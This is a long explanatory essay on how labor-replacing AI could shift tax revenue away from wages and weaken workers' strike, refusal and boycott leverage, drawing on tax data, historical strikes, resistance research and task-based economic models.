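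Labor-replacing AI would probably increase these rents at first. If a chip costs $10,000 a year to own and run and can do a job that pays $50,000, its owner can collect up to $40,000 a year in rent while chips are scarce. As manufacturers make more chips, competition pushes the price of the work toward $10,000, and more of the rent goes to whoever controls what is still scarce, such as electricity or land with a grid connection. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to make more money than ever. Since land and power stations can't leave the country, a government could tax or seize them much as Gulf rulers took over their oil fields. Income from AI could therefore become more like income from oil as AI gets cheaper.

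## What happens when tax revenue moves from wages to a few AI companies

Taxes on people's earnings supply nearly half the revenue of a typical rich state. In 2023, the latest year with complete figures, the average member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, got 25.5% of its tax revenue from social contributions and 23.7% from personal income tax, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Workers and employers pay social contributions to fund things like pensions and health care. Value-added taxes supplied another 20.5% of revenue, other consumption taxes 10.8%, corporate tax 11.9% and property taxes 5.1%. Some personal income tax comes from dividends and capital gains, so the share from work is a little lower, but wages also pay for most of the shopping that consumption taxes fall on.

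The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, depends more heavily on its workers for tax revenue. Income tax and social contributions bring in 63.5% of the total and corporate tax 8.6%, and the country has no value-added tax.

AI hasn't visibly reduced tax revenue yet. Tax revenue in OECD countries averaged a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, and both income tax and social contributions rose as a share of GDP in most member countries.

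### A budget with fewer wages

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes labor income at 30% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 24 units. If AI cuts the labor share to 30%, revenue falls to 19.5 units, and national income has to grow by about 23% to bring revenue back to 24. The government could close the gap without growth by raising the tax rate on capital income to about 21.4%.

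| | Labor share 60% | Labor share 30% | Labor share 30%, higher capital tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from workers | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 10.5 | 15 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 19.5 | 24 |
| Part that workers pay | 75% | 46% | 37.5% |

Growth restores the budget but leaves workers paying only 46% of it, and the higher capital tax reduces their share further. Under the earlier formula, a ruler grants a reform when s × e × v > c. If a reform is worth 10% of workers' income, their elasticity is 0.5 and the reform costs 2% of revenue, granting it would raise revenue by 3.75% in the original economy, 2.3% after the labor share falls, and 1.9% after the government raises the capital tax. The last figure is below the 2% cost, so with these numbers workers lose the reform when the government uses the capital tax to fix its budget. Raising the tax on wages to 45% would also fix the budget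 and keep workers' share of it at 56%, but it would be hard to justify to people whose incomes had just halved.

There is also a limit to what wage taxes can raise. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could collect from them as a share of national output:

a / (1 + ε × a)

Here a is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes reduce their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when the labor share is 60%, and 26% when it is 30%. The second figure is below the 34% of GDP that OECD governments now collect from all taxes together, and reaching it would take a tax rate of 87% on wages. As the labor share approaches zero, so does the limit. Output might grow enough that wage taxes still raise more money than they do today, as Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge. (Korinek has an unpaid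 seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.)

Forecasts for the US budget are more favorable. The economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner modeled scenarios ranging from broadly shared growth to mass job loss. In every one, AI reduced projected federal debt in 2056 by 39 to 49% of GDP, Gordon and Patel report in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. Debt would still rise from 101% of GDP to at least 126%, compared with 175% without AI. Much of the improvement comes from extra growth. The 23% in the example above amounts to only about 0.7% a year over 30 years, so a government could probably cope with a slow shift away from wages, but a shift over five years would be much harder.

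Debt fell most in the scenario where workers lost their jobs to AI and the savings went to people at the top. This weakens the prediction of a fiscal crisis, but it is bad for citizen leverage, because a government whose finances improve most when workers lose their jobs has no budgetary reason to prevent it.

### Ways to replace the lost taxes

Korinek and Lockwood mainly recommend a consumption tax. People pay it when they spend, whatever the source of the money, so it reaches the owners of AI companies as well as their remaining employees. A constant consumption tax of 25% has the same effect as a 20% tax on all wages plus a one-time 20% tax on all existing wealth, because either way a fifth of what people can spend goes to the state. A constant rate doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Raising all current US tax revenue this way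 would require a rate of about 37.5%, and at that level evasion and unpaid work at home would become serious problems.

A consumption tax doesn't apply to money that owners never spend. An owner who earns $10 billion from AI and spends $100 million pays tax only on the $100 million. The tax also does little for citizens' leverage, because shoppers barely notice it in prices. If they are spending public payments, the state is only collecting back some of its own money.

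Corporate tax applies directly to the income of AI companies, and shareholders pay most of it, though economists disagree about how much companies pass on to workers and customers. Multinational companies can avoid much of it by transferring ownership of software and patents to affiliates in low-tax countries. Most countries also let companies deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, which exempts much of the ordinary return on investment. A fast-growing company may have no profit to tax for years. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues for taxing the use of AI instead, partly because employers may lay people off before AI companies make a profit.

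Economists favor taxing rents, the earnings beyond what a company needs to stay in business, because the company will carry on after losing them. But rent is hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that paid off. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a model that has a one-in-five chance of earning $50 billion and otherwise earns nothing. On average it breaks even, so there is no rent, but if the model succeeds, the $40 billion profit looks like a windfall. A 50% tax on that profit would leave the company with $30 billion. The investment would then return $6 billion on average, less than its $10 billion cost, so the company would not make it. If the government also refunded half the loss when a model failed, the average return would rise back to $10 billion. Korinek and Lockwood say that such equal treatment of gains and losses is difficult to implement. Voters might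 also object to paying failed AI companies.

Rents from land, radio spectrum and rare earth deposits are easier to identify. These resources are hard or impossible to make more of, so taxing their owners does little to discourage production. Korinek and Lockwood expect such taxes to become more valuable as labor's share of income falls.

A token tax adds a percentage to what an AI provider charges for use. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the government gets 10 cents. Providers would pass some of this on to customers. The tax applies where the customer is, so a country with no AI companies could collect it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that cloud computing companies check the providers' token counts against their own records. If that fails, tax officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would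 inspect the model itself. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps. Providers can split the same text into fewer tokens or hide some of them, and a company that runs a free model on its own machines has no provider to report its use.

Both papers propose taxing only final consumption, to avoid discouraging businesses from using AI. But most AI use that replaces workers is business use. If a travel agency replaced its staff with AI, it would pay no token tax, and the government would collect revenue only through the sales tax on holidays. Taxing business use as well would cover the agency, but would raise the price of whatever businesses make with AI. Gordon and Patel also point out that a token tax can't both raise a lot of money and slow automation much, because slowing automation shrinks the tax base.

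Governments could also own part of the companies. Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance, because the shares pay most if AI does well and wage tax revenue shrinks. If the state buys the shares at the market price, taxpayers bear the cost and gain only if AI companies do better than investors already expect. If it takes them, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed for half the stock of three AI companies, existing shareholders bear the cost and future investors may fear that it will happen again. A state with large shareholdings also profits when the companies it regulates raise their prices.

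In Korinek and Lockwood's most extreme case, AI systems own all the capital and reinvest most of what they produce, so little is left for people to consume. The government then has to tax the AI's capital directly, choosing each year how much to take and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount future consumption, about 4%, and in another version it is 11%. The model assumes that the government can still tax AI systems that own the whole economy and wants to spend the revenue on people, but both assumptions are in doubt.

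### Will large taxpayers gain a voice or lose their property?

A state treats a few large taxpayers differently from millions of small ones. If five companies each supply 10% of revenue, any one of them can threaten the budget on its own, while a household that stops paying is fined. In Bates and Lien's model, the companies' influence depends on how easily they can move what the state taxes.

Ireland is the nearest existing case. Its corporate tax revenue has grown almost fivefold since 2015 and reached nearly €33 billion in 2025, about 24% of the €137 billion it collected in total tax, according to figures in The Irish Times' *State's total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). About ten foreign-owned groups have paid more than half of the corporate tax in recent years. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, the Irish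 government joined Apple in fighting the order and collected the money only after losing in court in 2024. The government was turning down more than it collected in corporate tax in all of 2016, partly to stay attractive to companies that could book their profits elsewhere. Irish citizens still have plenty of leverage, since income tax, social contributions and value-added tax bring in well over half of the revenue.

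Yukos, once one of Russia's largest oil companies, paid a lot of tax but gained no protection from it, because it couldn't move its oil fields abroad. Police arrested its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003. The tax authorities then demanded billions of dollars in back taxes, and the state company Rosneft acquired its main oil fields.

AI companies fall somewhere between the two. Their models can move abroad much more easily than their data centers, and the US government controls exports of the most advanced chips. A few large companies are also much easier to audit than a hundred million households, so the state needs less voluntary cooperation to collect taxes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan to require AI companies valued at $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress before doing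 business and to renew it every ten years. The plan is only a framework, but it shows how much power a government could claim over a few companies.

Earlier taxpayers, such as England's merchants, could withhold only money. An AI company whose systems do the work of ministries and armies can also withhold those systems, although the threat is weaker if a competitor's systems would work as well.

Five AI companies can each make a private arrangement with a finance minister, so they have less need than merchants did of institutions that other people can also use. Parliament was useful to lenders and taxpayers partly because there were too many of them to negotiate one by one. Merchants wanted independent courts, secure property and limits on the ruler, which did protect everyone to some extent after 1688, and optimists expect the companies to want the same. If the government seizes the companies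 instead, the rents go to whoever controls the government, and citizens gain only if they can still vote it out.

A country that buys AI from abroad may have to bargain over taxes with the companies' home government. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the revenue of its digital companies. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks. The token-tax paper suggests that countries should act in groups, as the European Union has done with its AI rules.

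### Plans to tax AI in the United States

Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in May 2026 for taxing AI companies on the energy their data centers use and spending the money on people. She objects that companies pay payroll taxes on workers but get tax breaks for buying technology, which she called "a tax penalty for hiring human beings," according to the Miami Herald.

Casar and two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced a bill in the summer that would charge large AI companies either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise automatically as unemployment increased above 5%. The money would fund jobs in construction, child care and elder care. Because the increase is automatic, workers wouldn't have to win a new vote in Congress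 when they had the least leverage, though a later Congress could still repeal the law.

Some people in the industry accept the idea of taxing AI. Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, and conceded that it was not in his economic interest. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson would use a tax on AI to subsidize education, because people may invest less in their own skills once machines compete with them.

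Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross receipts of data centers and remove several of their tax breaks. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so he is due to chair the Senate's tax committee in 2027. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the removal of tax breaks the best chance, because two Republican senators have introduced bills with a similar aim. None of these federal plans had become law by the end of November. President Trump can veto any tax bill, and the Democrats have 56 of the 67 senators needed to override him.

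Senator Mark Warner's proposal to end one tax break for AI data centers would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year. A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would also raise $3 billion a year. Either amount is less than 0.1% of the more than $5 trillion the federal government collects annually.

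## Refusing to work, to obey orders or to buy

Citizens who supply little of a government's revenue can still pressure it through noncooperation, which means collectively withdrawing work, obedience or spending to force a concession. How much this hurts depends on how easily a ruler or company can replace the workers, soldiers or buyers.

### Why a strike works

A strike costs both sides money, and the side that can bear its losses longer usually gets more of what it wants. One rough measure of the strikers' strength is the employer's daily loss divided by the strikers' lost pay. Suppose 100 crane operators who each earn $500 a day close a port that earns $2 million a day. They lose $50,000 a day in wages, so the ratio is 40. If 100 clerks on the same pay strike and the port loses only $60,000 a day, the ratio is 1.2, and the clerks will struggle to outlast their employer.

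The employer can cut its loss by replacing the strikers. If managers and remotely operated cranes keep 90% of the port running, the strike costs it $200,000 a day and the ratio falls to 4. US law lets employers permanently replace people who strike over pay, but it takes time to recruit and train replacements and persuade them to cross a picket line. Labor-replacing AI would remove most of that delay.

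Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, classifies the sources of workers' power using categories from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Associational power comes from organization, mainly unions and political parties. Structural power comes from workers' place in the economy and has two forms. Workers have marketplace bargaining power if their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power if a stoppage where they work would halt production elsewhere.

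The assembly line pushed these kinds of power in opposite directions. It simplified jobs, which made workers easier to replace, and it filled factories with people who had never belonged to a union. But it let a few activists stop a whole plant, and a strike at one parts factory could stop an entire company. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers occupied key General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, which kept the company from bringing in replacements. General Motors' output fell from about 50,000 cars in December to 125 in the first week of February, and it recognized the union soon afterwards.

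AI would weaken marketplace power in many occupations at once, while the few people left at critical points might keep their workplace power for longer. Strikes could also become rarer before AI can do the work. Silver cites Frances Piven and Richard Cloward's argument that workers' belief in their own power has itself been a source of power. If so, employees who expect a machine to replace them may not risk a strike they could still win.

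### Coal miners and oil workers

The best historical parallel for losing workplace power is the shift from coal to oil. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal gave workers political power because an industrial country's energy passed through a few mines, railways and docks that each needed many workers. Between 1881 and 1905, US coal miners struck about three times as often as the average worker in major industries. German miners' strikes in 1889 shocked the new Kaiser into abandoning Bismarck's hard line and supporting labor reforms. In Mitchell's account, the threat to energy supplies helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programs and universal suffrage.

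Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, since underground pressure drives it to the surface. Those workers stayed above ground under their managers' eyes, whereas pairs of miners had made most of their own decisions at the coal face. Pipelines replaced railways. Coal tended to travel along a branching network, where blocking the main line stopped everything, but oil tankers could load somewhere else if one field went on strike. Mitchell adds that American planners used Marshall Plan money to move Europe from coal to oil partly to weaken its miners.

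Oil workers could still find places to block the flow of oil. In 1948 strikers in Iraq shut the K3 pumping station, which supplied fuel to other stations on the pipeline, and held it for two weeks until the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. In 1978 Iranian oil workers began cutting the country's production, which fell from around 6 million barrels a day to less than 1 million within about four months and helped topple the shah.

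Miners sometimes lost strikes despite their strong position in the supply chain. When British miners cut coal supplies in the winter of 1973–74, the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost it. By the next national strike, in 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had built up coal stocks. Power stations burned more oil, many miners kept working, and the strikers gave up after a year. Coal generated most of Britain's electricity both times, so the miners' position can't explain the difference. The government's preparations and the split in the union explain more of it.

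A company can often move computing work to another data center if the staff at one walk out, so running AI models is more like oil than coal in this respect. Making the chips is closer to coal, because the most advanced ones come from a handful of factories.

### Who wins political change

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns in their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Chenoweth's 2020 update, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, covers 565 campaigns since 1900 to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. About 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded within a year of their peak, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

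People may choose nonviolence where they already expect to win, which would make it look more effective than it is. Chenoweth answers that the gap in success rates remains after accounting for the regime's type, repression and military strength, but such factors can't cover everything local organizers know about their government. The categories also overlap, since about 40% of the nonviolent campaigns had a violent fringe.

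The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8%. Chenoweth attributes the decline mostly to the movements themselves. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. Organizers came to rely on marches, which are easy to arrange through social media, and neglected general strikes, which disrupt the economy more. Organizing online also makes it easier for the police to identify people.

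Governments may deserve more of the blame for the decline than Chenoweth gives them. Peace Science Digest, summarizing Chenoweth's earlier work, reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. Either way, the decline began well before AI could replace many workers.

Strikes by essential workers can still get quick results. In February 2020, Hong Kong hospital staff walked out to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus, and the government closed all but three checkpoints.

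In *Manufacturing Dissent*, Butcher and Svensson (2016) used worldwide data from 1960 to 2006 to study where nonviolent campaigns begin. They argue that nonviolent resistance is more feasible where large social networks and the state depend on each other economically, and that these networks are larger and stronger in economies that rely on organized labor. Peace Science Digest reports that in developing regions of Africa, a slight increase in manufacturing raised the likelihood of nonviolent resistance by roughly 15% and made civil war less likely.

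Industrial workers also seem to be the most effective group once a campaign has started. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, recorded which social group dominated each major movement against a regime from 1900 to 2006. Democracy followed more often when industrial workers dominated, even after allowing for other explanations, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. In a summary of the study, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, they add that peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform, perhaps because peasants lacked either the power or the motivation to bring it about.

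Workers did not always bring about democracy. In many of the earliest democracies, in Europe and Latin America, elites extended the vote as part of their own rivalries. Workers often played a crucial part later, when dictatorships fell in southern Europe and Latin America in the late twentieth century.

The likely effect of AI depends heavily on why industrial workers succeed. They may win because their strikes are expensive, and AI would directly weaken that advantage. Dahlum and colleagues also stress that workers can coordinate through unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties. People without jobs could in principle build equally good organizations, but they would have no workplace to bring them together and no wages to pay dues.

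### Soldiers and police who refuse

Large movements often win because the people ordered to stop them refuse. Chenoweth gives the example of Serbia in 2000, when security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators and Slobodan Milošević lost power. Officers refuse more often when crowds are larger and more varied, partly because they are more likely to have relatives in the crowd.

A refusal fails if the ruler can find someone else who will obey. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a general who commanded an army group near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The government jailed him, and his troops advanced under other officers.

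The number of people a ruler needs therefore matters as much as how willing they are. Suppose a ruler has 20 military units and needs 15 of them to put down an uprising. If each unit independently has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that at least 15 obey is about 2%. If drones and automated surveillance reduce the requirement to two units, the ruler is almost certain to find them at the same refusal rate. Even if each unit has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least two obey is 61%. Real refusals aren't independent, since soldiers who see one unit refuse may copy it, but a ruler who needs only two units can keep them away from the rest.

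*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites the US Defense Department's Replicator program, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems, as a sign of where weapons development is heading. The essay concedes that such weapons still need supply chains and maintenance, so engineers and mechanics could refuse to keep them running. But a ruler could vet and pay a few thousand technicians far more carefully than an army conscripted from the whole population.

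Developers could also train military AI to reject illegal orders, as the law already requires of soldiers. That might prevent some massacres, but whoever controls the training would decide which orders the system rejects, whereas a conscript's refusal limits a ruler because the ruler doesn't control it.

### Recent strikes over automation

Workers with strong positions have recently won money and some control over automation, but rarely a right to stop it.

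| Dispute | What workers wanted on automation | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| US East and Gulf Coast ports, 2024–25 | An end to semi-automated cranes | The cranes stay, but ports must hire workers when they add technology, and full automation remains off the table |
| Film and television writers, 2023 | Limits on AI-written scripts | Studios can't credit AI as a writer or force writers to use it, and must disclose AI material that they hand to writers |
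| Film and television actors, 2023 | Control over digital copies of themselves | Studios need consent and must pay for copies, and must notify the union before using wholly synthetic performers |
| Hyundai, South Korea, 2026 | A veto over robots | Information and joint discussions |

The dockworkers had a lot of workplace power because their ports handle more than half of US ocean imports. When 45,000 of them struck for three days in October 2024, shipping prices jumped and cargo piled up, Maritime Professional reported. JPMorgan analysts estimated that the strike cost the economy about $5 billion a day, or over $110,000 per striker, although much of the cargo was only delayed. The dockworkers went back after employers agreed to a 62% raise over six years, which would lift top pay from $39 to $63 an hour. The two sides left automation for further talks, with a deadline in January.

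The cranes stack containers, and one person in an office can operate several of them at once (Journal of Commerce, 2024). The union wanted to reverse earlier concessions that had allowed them. Instead, the January deal gave the ports more freedom to introduce technology in return for a promise of new hires, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Fortune (2025). The deal also bans full automation, but the previous contract already prohibited fully automated terminals (S&P Global, 2023). The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced that nearly 99% of voting members had approved the contract. It expires in September 2030, when the union may have to defend these protections again with better machines on the market.

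Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118. Their terms on AI were stronger than the dockworkers', probably because the studios had no AI that could write or act well enough to keep production going. Workers are in about the best position to bargain when a technology threatens their future jobs but can't yet replace them during a strike, and that position is temporary.

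After Hyundai announced plans to put humanoid robots on its production lines, its Korean workers' union demanded a veto over the robots, and 92% of the union's voters authorized a strike in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). The partial strike that began in July was the car industry's first over humanoids, according to Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, though pay and bonuses were also in dispute.

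The union struck for 60 hours, which stopped the lines for 120 hours across two shifts. Industry estimates in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal as attention turns to Kia* put the loss at 55,200 cars and over 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales. Hyundai's own figure was more than 1 trillion won, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*. The union valued the settlement at 40.84 million won (about $29,000) per member this year, or 1.6 trillion won for roughly 40,000 members. Hyundai would have paid part of this without a strike, and lost sales overstate its loss because it also saved on parts and can build some of the cars later. Even so, 60 hours without these workers seems to have cost the company about as much as a generous pay deal.

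The union had to settle for promises on robots. Hyundai agreed to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028, to share its plans for new technology, and to hold further talks about jobs when it starts new businesses. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) reported that members approved the deal with 61.55% of the vote. That was far less support than the American dockworkers had given their own deal. Hyundai can also avoid its Korean union, since it plans to use the humanoid robots first at its factory in the US state of Georgia, where that union has no members.

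There is little evidence yet that exposure to AI has changed how often people strike or what they win. The US government counted 33 strikes and lockouts of at least 1,000 workers in 2023 and 31 in 2024, about twice the yearly average of the 2010s, but low unemployment and high inflation explain the rise better than AI does. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, have argued that the option to automate holds down pay even when the employer never uses it. They based this on a model fitted to US data from before the current AI systems, so it gives a reason to expect an effect from AI but doesn't measure one.

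AI has so far increased some workers' leverage. A day's lost production at a chip factory is now worth more than ever, and employees at Samsung and SK hynix, whose memory chips are essential to AI data centers, won record bonuses. This raised the Hyundai union's expectations too. According to the Kyunghyang Shinmun column that compared AI economies with oil states, Samsung's bonus fight will probably prove a one-off, because AI will eventually replace those workers as well.

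### Whether companies need customers who earn wages

Many people find it reassuring that companies need customers. The argument is that if everyone loses their wages to AI, nobody will be able to buy what the machines make, so companies will have to keep employing people or support making payments to them.

The usual example is Henry Ford, who roughly doubled his workers' pay to $5 a day in 1914, supposedly so that they could buy his cars. Ford's more pressing problem was that people kept quitting. He hired about 52,000 workers in 1913 to keep 14,000 jobs filled. Even if every worker had bought a new car each year, they would have bought only 7% of the roughly 200,000 he was making.

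No single company has a reason to pay wages to sustain consumer demand. Suppose a company uses AI to replace staff who earn $100 million a year and spend 0.1% of their pay on its products. It saves $100 million a year, minus the cost of the AI, and loses $100,000 in sales. Nearly all the lost spending would have gone to other companies, which face the same choice.

If millions of people lost their wages within a year or two, consumer spending would collapse before other demand replaced it. Companies as a group would lose sales, so both business owners and the government would want to get money to households quickly. This would give people some protection during a fast transition, but it is weak leverage because it lasts only until other buyers take their place.

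An economy needs buyers for its output, but they don't have to be ordinary households. Companies buy machines and buildings, governments buy weapons and roads, and rich owners buy whatever they like. Here is an invented economy before and after AI replaces most labor:

| Buyer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary households | 50 | 15 |
| Wealthy owners | 20 | 40 |
| Companies investing | 18 | 65 |
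| Government | 12 | 30 |
| Total output | 100 | 150 |

Output could grow by half even while ordinary households buy 70% less. Companies that expect few household customers could still invest heavily, building power stations, mines and data centers for one another, for a state that wants a stronger army, or for owners who want their companies to grow. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an end point at which almost all economic activity serves AI operations, such as vast computing infrastructure whose calculations have nothing to do with human needs.

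Some economies have relied less on consumer spending. Household consumption is only about 40% of GDP in China, compared with nearly 70% in the United States, and investment makes up much of the difference. In 1944 the US federal government bought more than 40% of the country's output. Both economies needed enormous numbers of workers, so they show only that output can grow for years when consumers buy a smaller share of it. In China, weak household demand has also left factories with spare capacity and falling prices.

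The rich already account for much of American consumer spending. Moody's Analytics, a research firm, estimated in early 2025 that the top tenth of earners, households making about $250,000 or more, accounted for 49.7% of it, up from about 36% three decades earlier. On that estimate, spending by the other nine tenths equals around 35% of GDP. The government's household spending survey puts the top tenth's share much lower, at about a quarter, but surveys tend to miss some of what rich people spend. Most of the top tenth are managers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals who live on their pay rather than on what they own, and many of their jobs are exposed to AI. If AI cut their incomes too, companies would lose their best customers and depend on a much smaller group.

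### What boycotts achieve

A boycott usually moves spending from one company to another, so it can badly hurt a company while having little effect on the economy or the government. Conservative customers stopped buying Bud Light in 2023 after it worked with a transgender influencer. The beer lost its place as America's best seller, and its owner's US revenue fell by 10.5% in the second quarter, because drinkers could easily switch to another brand.

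Most boycotts don't cost companies much. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts that US newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies conceded in a minority of cases, mainly when the boycott got a lot of press coverage. They seem to concede more to protect their reputation than to recover lost sales. This pressure could still work after people lose their wages, but only if the company still cares what the public thinks of it.

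Boycotts of a public service can put pressure on a government, but they work best when most of the customers take part. Black residents, who made up about three quarters of the bus riders in Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the buses for 381 days in 1955 and 1956. The bus company lost so much money that it wanted to settle. The city refused, and segregation on the buses ended only after the Supreme Court ruled against it.

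Households would have trouble boycotting the companies that sell AI, because those companies earn much of their money by selling to other businesses. A customer who objects to a bank's AI can change banks, but if every bank buys from the same three developers, the developers lose nothing.

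## Who is still needed when automation is partial, and whether AI can be built to keep people needed

A strike hurts an employer or a government only if the strikers are hard to replace, and AI won't make everyone replaceable at the same time. While AI can do only some of the work, the people who do the rest may have more leverage than they had before. How much leverage the whole population keeps depends on how many such people there are, and on whether developers could build AI that keeps more people needed.

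### Tasks and bottlenecks

Economists usually treat a job, or a whole economy, as a collection of tasks that either people or machines can do. Employers give each task to whichever does it more cheaply. In the best-known version of this task model, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, automation displaces people from some tasks but also lowers costs, which can raise demand for the tasks that people still do. Innovation also creates new tasks, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

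In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans discusses Amodei's remark that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Suppose a legal case takes ten hours, nine for reviewing documents and one for deciding on strategy. If AI takes over the review, each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. If lower prices bring in ten times as many clients, all the lawyers keep their jobs. If they bring in only three times as many, a firm with 100 lawyers needs 30. But each of those 30 is harder to do without, because a lawyer who walks out now stops ten times as many cases.

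People may also do the remaining work better because they have more time for it. Gans and Avi Goldfarb adapt the O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, in which one weak task spoils the whole product. Suppose a worker splits eight hours evenly between four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the four qualities, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over three of the tasks at a quality of 2 each, the worker can spend all eight hours on the fourth, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 64.

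If the machine could do the fourth task only at a quality of 1, a walkout would cut output to 8, a loss of 88%. At a quality of 6, the same walkout would cut output by 25%, and at 8 it would have no effect, even though the worker is just as skilled. But if the machine gets better at the other three tasks, the worker's contribution becomes more valuable. Bottleneck workers' pay could therefore keep rising until shortly before AI replaces them, so high pay is weak evidence that their leverage will last.

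Marginal Revolution's blog post *O-Ring Automation* (2026) presents this research as reassuring about labor's share of income. The research gives good reason to distrust forecasts that simply count the tasks AI can do, but it is reassuring only while there is still a bottleneck that AI can't handle.

### An economy with no human bottlenecks

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers what happens when AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.) He calls work a bottleneck if growth eventually stalls without it, and his examples include energy production, science and policing. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without it, and his examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

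As compute grows, AI takes over all the bottlenecks. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because if people alone did some essential task, the output of everything else would race ahead of it, and it would pay to use AI for that task too. People may still do some supplementary work because it isn't worth the compute to automate it. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

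Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People earn the value of the compute they save. If replicating an accountant would use compute that could otherwise produce $50,000 a year, she earns $50,000. Supplementary workers earn less than their work would cost to automate, or someone would automate it.

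The labor share, which is H / (Q + H) in this formula, falls toward zero as compute grows, even if total wages rise. If total wages grow from 60 to 80 while output grows from 100 to 8,000, the share drops from 60% to 1%.

Workers' leverage depends on whether the formula for output adds labor and capital or multiplies them. A common description of today's economy multiplies them, for instance as K^0.4 × L^0.6. If half the workers stop, output falls by 34%, and if they all stop, it falls to zero, so the labor share understates the damage a general strike could do. Restrepo's formula adds them. In that economy, "we would not be missed," as Restrepo puts it, because a strike by everyone would reduce output only by what workers earn, which is 1% of output in the example.

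That point could be a long way off even after AI can do everything. Restrepo uses estimates of about 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and at least 10^16 for one human brain. Three billion workers' brains would then total 3 × 10^25, or 30,000 times as much as the computers. If replicating people's work took that much compute, the labor share could stay above half until the world's compute had grown 30,000-fold. But AI may need far less compute than a brain for many jobs, and the estimate of the world's compute is a few years old, so this is a very rough guess.

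Restrepo also argues that average wages can't fall below their level before AI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land and other scarce resources. It also assumes that whoever controls the land and the police would leave the zone alone, which people without leverage can't count on.

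Some workers also suffer large losses that the average doesn't show. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and better algorithms arrive in bursts, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large premiums, and each group's pay drops suddenly once AI can do all of that group's tasks.

### Who stays essential for longest

Myerson divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home in the pandemic because they receive information, apply their knowledge to it and send out more, and "caretakers", who had to go out because they look after things and people in a particular place. He thinks networkers are more at risk because AI can in principle learn any job that someone does entirely through the internet. Motors replaced muscles in the nineteenth century, while electric communication made brains more useful. He suggests that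 the large, educated middle class that grew up in the following century may have helped democracy spread. AI could push people back toward caretaking and leave fewer people directing larger organizations.

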